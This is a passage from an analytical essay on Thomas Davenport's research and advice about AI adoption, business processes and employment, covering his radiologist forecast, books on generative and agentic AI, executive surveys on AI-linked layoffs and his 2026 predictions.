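But a company's headcount does not show the full effect on jobs. In most of the process automation projects, the company had already moved the tasks to outside contractors, so any job losses would fall on the contractors' staff. Many chatbot projects were meant to handle more enquiries without hiring, and the people a company would otherwise have hired are not counted as job losses. Davenport and Ronanki did expect losses in offshore outsourcing. They advised companies that wanted a smaller payroll to end outsourcing or not replace people who left. These methods are gentler than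 the 10,000 job cuts Pacific Bell announced, but they still eliminate jobs.

In one of their cases, an American clothing chain tried using machine learning to choose stock. Its buyers, who were used to relying on their intuition, asked the chief merchandising officer to cancel the project. "If you're going to trust this, what do you need me for?" was a typical comment. He kept the project and told them they would have time for more valuable work, such as understanding younger customers. Davenport and Ronanki do not report whether the buyers got that time.

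Davenport gave the same advice at book length in *The AI Advantage* (2018), arguing that companies should leave curing cancer to others and look for "low-hanging fruit". He expected AI to improve products, processes and decisions in important but largely invisible ways.

### From small projects to going all in

In *Working with AI* (2022), Davenport and Steven Miller of Singapore Management University described 29 cases of people who used AI in their daily work. Davenport later recalled that things seemed to be going well for these workers, and that almost none expected large-scale automation of their jobs soon. The cases help show how people and software divide a job, but they are poor evidence about job losses because Davenport and Miller chose people who were working with AI, which left out anyone it had replaced. The two allowed for a different future in the last section of their final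 chapter, headed "If the Singularity Comes, All Bets Are Off", which refers to a hypothetical point at which AI far exceeds human ability.

*All In on AI* (2023), which Davenport wrote with Nitin Mittal, a senior consultant at Deloitte, describes 30 companies that had adopted AI aggressively. According to Stern Strategy Group, a speakers' agency that represents Davenport, these companies had used AI to change their strategies and processes and to build new networks of partner firms. The companies Davenport studied in this period included DBS, a Singaporean bank.

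Davenport and Mittal called their accompanying article in *Harvard Business Review* "Stop Tinkering with AI". Five years earlier, Davenport and Ronanki had told its readers not to start with moon shots. A company could follow both pieces of advice by starting with small projects and then committing to many of them, and the 2018 article did recommend planning for larger changes. Still, the emphasis had shifted toward the risk of attempting too little.

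The companies in the book were also unusual. In *Working with Smart Machines*, Davenport and Miller wrote that successful large-scale use of AI was still concentrated in a fraction of the world's companies. Readers can learn from a study of 30 enthusiasts what commitment involves, but not how many companies committed as heavily and gained little. The same limit applied to the work on analytical competitors in 2006.

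### Deloitte, MIT and the vendors

Ronanki and Mittal both worked at Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm that sells companies advice on AI and help with installing it. Davenport has been a senior adviser to its analytics and AI practice since 2010. The name of his role has varied slightly in his biographies over the years. In the one attached to his 2026 retrospective, he is listed as an "independent senior advisor" to Deloitte's programme for chief data and analytics officers.

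Davenport also dates his work at MIT from 2010. He is a research fellow of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which studies how digital technology affects business and work, and he teaches analytics and AI in the business school's courses for executives. His professorship is at Babson, not MIT, as the initiative's profile, *Thomas Davenport*, shows. He was a visiting professor at Harvard Business School (2012–2013) and Oxford's Saïd Business School (2020–2023).

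Since 2012 he has advised a number of smaller companies as well. His CV names ten, including:

- DataRobot, whose software automates the building of machine learning models
- Tamr, which uses machine learning to combine data from different databases
- Mu Sigma, which does analytics work for other companies
- Recorded Future, which analyses information from the internet to anticipate events

These connections let Davenport see inside many companies' projects, as he first had at Index. A professor working alone would have struggled to get that access. Deloitte supplied the survey of 250 executives for the 2018 article, and some of the companies in it were Deloitte clients.

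Davenport's ties to Deloitte also gave him a commercial interest in the subject. He and Ronanki wrote that every large company should be exploring AI, a view that suited Deloitte's business. One of their examples of success was Deloitte's own audit practice, which used AI to read contracts. Reassurance about jobs is also good for business, because executives are more comfortable buying AI if they do not expect it to lead to layoffs.

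None of this makes the findings false, and some of the advice went against the sellers' interests. Davenport and Ronanki criticised the hype around AI and warned about projects that executives, influenced by vendors, had forced on their companies. They also disclosed that they held posts at Deloitte and that its clients appeared in the article.

Davenport's ties to the smaller companies were disclosed less consistently. The 2018 article does not mention his advisory work for Tamr, although it praises the kind of data matching that Tamr sells. He also wrote teaching cases about two companies he advised, Recorded Future (2013) and Mu Sigma (2015, in a case that also covered the casino company Caesars). His CV lists all of these roles but gives one starting date for the group, so it does not show which ones overlapped with his writing. "Independent" presumably means that he is not a Deloitte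 employee, which does not remove the interest.

### Testing a forecast: radiologists

Most of Davenport's claims about augmentation were too general to test, but he made a more specific one about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five or ten years. Davenport and Keith Dreyer, vice chairman of radiology at Massachusetts General Hospital, replied in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2018, predicting that the great majority of radiologists would still have jobs in the decades to come.

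Ridley gives their reasons in *4 reasons why AI won't replace radiologists*. Besides reading images, radiologists consult other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures. Hospitals were a long way from fitting AI into their routines. Developers lacked large collections of images labelled with a confirmed diagnosis. Regulators and insurers would also have to decide who was responsible for AI's mistakes and how to pay for its use.

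So far the forecast has held. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000 according to one survey, up 9% in a year. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure of $520,000, which is still 48% more than in 2015.

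Longer-run figures are less dramatic. A Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* found that the number of practising radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Training positions grew by 33% between 2010 and 2025, so hospitals did not follow Hinton's advice. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

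Some of the four grounds have held up better than others. The technical obstacles have shrunk considerably. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine (2026). On some images AI now matches or exceeds radiologists. The variety of the work and the rules on payment still protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

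Demand also matters, because AI could save labour on each scan while hospitals still hired more radiologists to read a growing number of scans. Researchers disagree about whether imaging is growing. In a 2026 article, the Harvard economist David Cutler and colleagues claimed that declining use of imaging had let the US manage without more radiologists. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies radiology, replied that the article relied on data ending in 2016 and that workloads had since reached record levels, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*.

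Eight years is also a short time in which to test a forecast about decades. The Radiological Society of North America reported that about 32% of respondents to an informal poll at its 2025 meeting sided with a radiologist who argued that AI was ready to read chest X-rays on its own. Davenport and Dreyer had also warned that radiologists who refused to work with AI might find their jobs threatened, but the employment figures do not separate radiologists who use AI from those who do not.

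Davenport and Dreyer expected that the jobs of lawyers, financial planners and accountants would also change but not disappear. Radiology is a favourable case to generalise from, however, because much of the work of accountants and junior lawyers, unlike a radiologist's, needs no licensed person's signature before a client will pay for it.

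## Generative AI, agents and a changed view of jobs, 2023–2026

Davenport was a professor of analytics at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business in 2024–25, while keeping his chair in information technology and management at Babson. In 2025 Babson made him the first faculty director of its Metropoulos Institute for Technology and Entrepreneurship, which opened in 2024. He still held that post in 2026, according to Babson College's *Metropoulos Institute Welcomes New Executive Director Stefan Esposito*. He remains a fellow of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and Silicon Guild's *Thomas H. Davenport* also lists a fellowship at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

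His role as an adviser to Deloitte probably continued into 2026, though this is less clear. The biography under an essay he published in May 2026 includes the role, and his CV gives no end date. But that biography also uses an old name for the MIT initiative, so it may be out of date. The biographies in MIT Sloan's *Action items for AI decision makers in 2026* and from Silicon Guild omit the role.

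### Four books on adopting AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and soon any office worker could try generative AI, which produces text, code, images and other content. Most of the systems Davenport had studied until then needed specialists to build them. Between 2024 and January 2026 he co-wrote four books of advice on this change.

In *All Hands on Tech* (2024), Davenport and the entrepreneur and investor Ian Barkin argue that employees outside the IT department can now build simple software, automate parts of their own jobs and analyse data, and that companies should encourage them. An accounts clerk who knows which step of the month-end routine wastes time no longer has to wait for a programmer to fix it. The risks are leaked data and badly built programs that someone else must later repair. Davenport and Barkin also presented an MIT Sloan Management Review webinar on the subject,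 *How Grassroots Automation Speeds Digital Success*, which covered ways to limit both risks. Having employees redesign their own work was a considerable change from the 1990s, when outside experts had usually done it.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with the automation specialist Pascal Bornet and others, makes the case for agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Its main claim is that software that can act, not just answer questions, will change how companies organise their work.

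Davenport wrote *The New Science of Customer Relationships* (2025) with Jim Sterne, who runs a firm that guides organisations adopting AI. They argue that AI lets companies keep their long-standing promise to treat each customer as an individual, and do so at scale, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The New Science of Customer Relationships* (2025). The analytical competitors of 2006 had a similar aim when they predicted what each customer would pay.

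Faisal Hoque, Erik Nelson and Davenport published the fourth book, *Reimagining Government*, on 6 January 2026. They assume that public agencies will adopt AI and argue that they should do so systematically, by checking each use against the agency's mission, planning for its risks and spreading money over several projects. They also warn that their frameworks will fail in agencies that ignore employees' views. Kirkus Reviews welcomed the book as "centrist" in a genre full of very ambitious proposals.

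### Back to the business process

In January 2025 Davenport returned to his first subject. Davenport and Redman (2025), in *How to Marry Process Management and AI*, set out seven steps for improving a process from end to end. Thomas Redman is a consultant on data quality. A company should:

1. Put someone in charge of the process.
2. Identify its customers.
3. Map how it works now.
4. Set measures of performance.
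5. Choose technologies that could automate parts of it.
6. Redesign the work.
7. Keep monitoring the results.

The advice to measure the old process and consider the technology before settling the new design comes from Davenport's 1990 paper with James Short. The steps of assigning an owner at the start and monitoring at the end are new. The 1990 list ended with a prototype, roughly the stage at which many reengineering projects got into trouble.

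The tools for measurement have also improved. Process mining software reconstructs how work flows through a company from the records that its computer systems keep. It can time an order from start to finish, which nobody had ever done at one manufacturer described in the 1990 paper. But it does not show why people take the steps they do. Davenport warned in an interview with Grisold, Janiesch and colleagues (2024), in *BPM is Dead, Long Live BPM!*, that the software can give managers an "illusion of control". He also said he had learned that people do not slavishly follow a process someone has designed for them.

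In the same interview, Davenport explained why he thought generative AI needed this discipline. Companies were starting to doubt that it made them more productive, and most could not tell because they had not measured the work beforehand. He wanted them to compare employees who used it with employees who did not. He also worried that people would not check its output. In an MIT experiment he described, 68% of participants were content with what the model had written without looking at it.

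His own early studies lacked the kind of comparison he recommended. Few companies took the advice. He and Randy Bean, a consultant who surveys data executives every year, had predicted that controlled experiments would spread in 2025, but they later conceded that this "didn't really happen much".

Redesign was also rare. In his May 2026 essay *Why It's Hard to Redesign Work Processes with AI*, Davenport blamed the effort involved. Most companies, particularly in the US, do not know exactly what their processes are or who is responsible for them, and putting a new design into practice can take many months and many millions of dollars. He thought the results could justify the effort, and cited an experiment in which startups that redesigned whole workflows around AI earned 90% more revenue than equally equipped startups that mainly used it to speed up single tasks. Startups have few old systems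 and habits to replace, though, so a large company should not expect a similar gain.

He ended the essay with a comparison to the 1990s, when several companies he knew had claimed to be reengineering but were just laying people off. He thought companies were now doing the same with AI, because layoffs were much easier than redesigning the work.

### "Right for about a decade"

Davenport described his new view of jobs in *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, a 2026 interview with his own college, Babson. He recalled the argument in *Only Humans Need Apply* that augmentation was both the most likely outcome and the smartest choice. "That was right for about a decade," he said. He now thought anyone not worried about AI and the labour market was not paying attention.

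He said this was because AI itself had changed. Before generative AI, most systems helped companies make better decisions, such as what price to charge or which customers should get an offer. He calls this analytical AI and said it had not replaced many jobs. Generative and agentic AI create content and perform tasks, which is what many marketers, journalists and software developers are paid to do.

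The distinction makes sense for the examples he gives. When a model predicts which customers will leave, someone still has to write to them, whereas a generative system can write the letter and an agent can send it. But the distinction does not fit his earlier evidence very well. The process automation software in his 2018 study with Rajeev Ronanki also performed tasks, yet few of those projects had reduced a company's headcount. The ability to perform tasks therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the range of tasks probably matters more. The older software followed fixed rules in a few office systems, while a generative model can attempt most work that consists of reading and writing.

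Davenport's change of mind is also smaller than it sounds. He had already told an MIT audience in 2016 that eight lawyers might do the work of ten. In 2026 he said only that "some degree of job loss is likely", and declined to say how much or how soon. He had mainly lost confidence that augmentation would remain the usual result.

His most specific worry was about people starting their careers. Junior employees often get the structured, repetitive tasks that AI handles best, and they learn the trade by doing them. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but runs short of experienced staff years later. It may hope to recruit them from competitors, but that cannot work if they have stopped training people too. Davenport said nobody had figured out where the experienced workers would come from.

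He remained scornful of numerical forecasts. He said that all the predictions of jobs lost or gained through AI had been "horribly wrong" and that most had overstated the losses. He mentioned bank tellers, whose numbers stayed fairly stable for decades after cash machines arrived. That example is only partly reassuring, because American banks have employed fewer and fewer tellers since about 2010, as customers became able to bank on their phones.

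Davenport also called for regulation and for government help for people who lose their jobs. "And we're doing nothing," he said. In 2016 his advice had been mostly for individual workers, who were supposed to stay useful by stepping in, up or aside. A new graduate who can't get hired has no job in which to do this, so it is reasonable that Davenport turned his attention to governments. He did not say in the interview what the regulation should require or who should pay for the help.

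### A survey of a thousand executives

Davenport's main evidence about AI and layoffs comes from a survey he ran with Laks Srinivasan, his co-founder at the Return on AI Institute. They questioned 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries in late 2025 and early 2026, interviewed 12 AI leaders and published their report in March 2026.

In *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, Hoque, Davenport and Scade report that about 60% of organisations had laid people off or reduced hiring and connected this with AI, but only 2% had made large headcount reductions based on AI they had put to use. Their main example is the payments company Block, which cut nearly half its staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, presented the decision as a bet on where the technology was heading, and also admitted that he had hired too many people during the pandemic.

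In the Babson interview, the 2% is instead the share of companies with the technology in place to replace the jobs, among those announcing AI-related cuts. That would mean the other 98% could not do what they claimed, which is a much stronger statement about a different group.

Accounts of the other figures vary as well. HRTech Cube's *Study*, which reproduces the institute's press release, reports that nearly 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of AI. This contradicts a figure of 60% for layoffs and reduced hiring together. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports 60% reducing headcount and 90% holding back on hiring, which would remove the contradiction.

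HRD also quotes the report's claim that cuts in anticipation of AI, "actual or planned", were thirty times as common as cuts from real implementation. That ratio, 60% divided by 2%, is too high because the 60% covers reductions of any size and the 2% covers only large ones. A company that installed a chatbot and then laid off 5% of its call centre staff would not count towards the 2%.

Surveying executives is a sensible way to find out whether companies are acting on expectations, because executives know why they made a decision, or at least what reason they gave. The survey cannot show how many jobs disappeared, because a firm with 200 employees counts as much as one with 200,000. It also cannot show whether the jobs would have gone anyway, because executives who want to impress investors have a reason to credit AI for cuts they had already planned.

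The results of such surveys also depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how. Development Corporate contrasts a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI with the US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey, in which about 18% of businesses did that December. Davenport and Srinivasan found that 90% of organisations were getting a moderate amount or a great deal of value from AI. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, cites an Atlanta Federal Reserve study in which about 90% of executives believed AI had not yet made their companies more productive. Both findings can be true if "value" includes benefits that do not show up as productivity.

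Davenport and Srinivasan also reported that 85% of organisations that formally report AI's value to their boards or investors get high value from it, against 15% of those that do not measure or report it. They attribute the gap to measurement, but companies with good results have more reason to report them, so the high value probably explains some of the reporting. The same problem weakened Davenport's claims for analytics in 2006.

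Scaled Agile sponsors the institute behind the survey, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet*. Scaled Agile sells management training, and the survey report recommends training for both leaders and staff, so that advice may reflect a commercial interest. The finding about layoffs is less open to this suspicion, since few buyers of AI would welcome it.

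### Are companies regretting the cuts?

Hoque and colleagues argue that companies are starting with a target for headcount when they should start by working out which tasks AI can improve. They support this with a survey of 600 human resources leaders who had made AI-driven layoffs. Only 8.4% said the restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would do the same again. More than half said the AI had needed more human oversight than they expected.

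Some companies have hired people back. Careerminds research reported by HRD found that nearly a third of employers had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion and found that 80% had reduced their workforce. Angelo (2026) reports no correlation between these reductions and higher returns.

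Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, suggests a reason. He and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that opinions of AI fell sharply after companies announced AI layoffs. Firms whose employees disliked AI were also less productive, though this may be partly because badly run companies have both unhappy staff and poor results. Investors gave executives little encouragement either, as the average share price reaction was close to zero.

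All of this supports the advice to wait until the technology works, but it does not show that AI will be unable to do these jobs later. A company that rehires in 2026 may cut the same roles again once it has a better system.

### How his 2026 forecasts have fared

Davenport and Bean publish predictions every January. The latest set is *Five Trends in AI and Data Science for 2026*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They expected the AI investment bubble to deflate, "probably soon", and the economy to suffer. They also expected more companies to build "AI factories" (shared collections of data, software and methods for producing new AI systems quickly) and to move generative AI from individual helpers to company-wide projects. They thought agents would disappoint in 2026 but handle most transactions in many large business processes within about five years. They also expected executives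 to keep disagreeing about who should manage AI.

Davenport's prediction about the bubble has been the least accurate. He told Babson that he could see the bubble beginning to deflate, but the investment boom was still under way in early December.

The record on agents is mixed. In January Davenport and Bean wrote that agents made too many mistakes for any process involving big money, and that attackers could hijack them by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Agents have improved a great deal since then, especially at programming, so Davenport's remark to Babson that AI systems still make basic errors is now a weaker reason for doubt. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) describes companies using AI in more of their departments, including agents that act on their own across workflows. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

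Adoption has been slower. In a Deloitte survey, 42% of leaders said their organisations had tested or deployed agents, but only 15% had several agents working together at scale, often on low-risk, low-return tasks. Deloitte sells help with such systems, so it has little reason to understate their use. Davenport and Bean's argument that organisations change much more slowly than AI has held up well. It is too early to judge their five-year forecast, which they noted was more optimistic than the ten years suggested by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

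The evidence partly supports Davenport's view that AI has not had much effect on jobs so far. Goldman Sachs, cited by Hoque and colleagues, estimated that AI had lowered US job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year and added roughly 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was about half the share who had expected this a year earlier, the kind of overestimate Davenport had complained about.

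Other figures fit Davenport's position less well. S&P Global found that the share of private firms worldwide reporting job losses from AI over the previous 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. The losses were in fields including office support, translation, manufacturing and customer service. Goldman's estimate is small as a share of the workforce, but it amounts to about 190,000 jobs in a year.

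Layoff announcements look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. TechTarget (2026) cites a count of more than 127,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026, over 97,000 of them attributed to AI. The count includes layoffs made to pay for AI investment as well as those in which software replaced people, and TechTarget doubts that replacement explains most of the total.

Davenport's own survey is hard to reconcile with the claim that little has happened. If 60% of organisations have cut staff or slowed hiring with AI in mind, then AI is already affecting employment, even where the software does not yet work. Hoque and colleagues distinguish AI-washing, in which a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, from anticipatory cuts, in which it acts on a real belief about what AI will soon do. The Babson interview treats them as the same, but anticipatory cuts would not have happened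 without AI.

More job cuts in anticipation of AI are likely. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites a Mercer survey in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. Only 32% of executives in the survey thought their organisations were good at combining people's work with AI.
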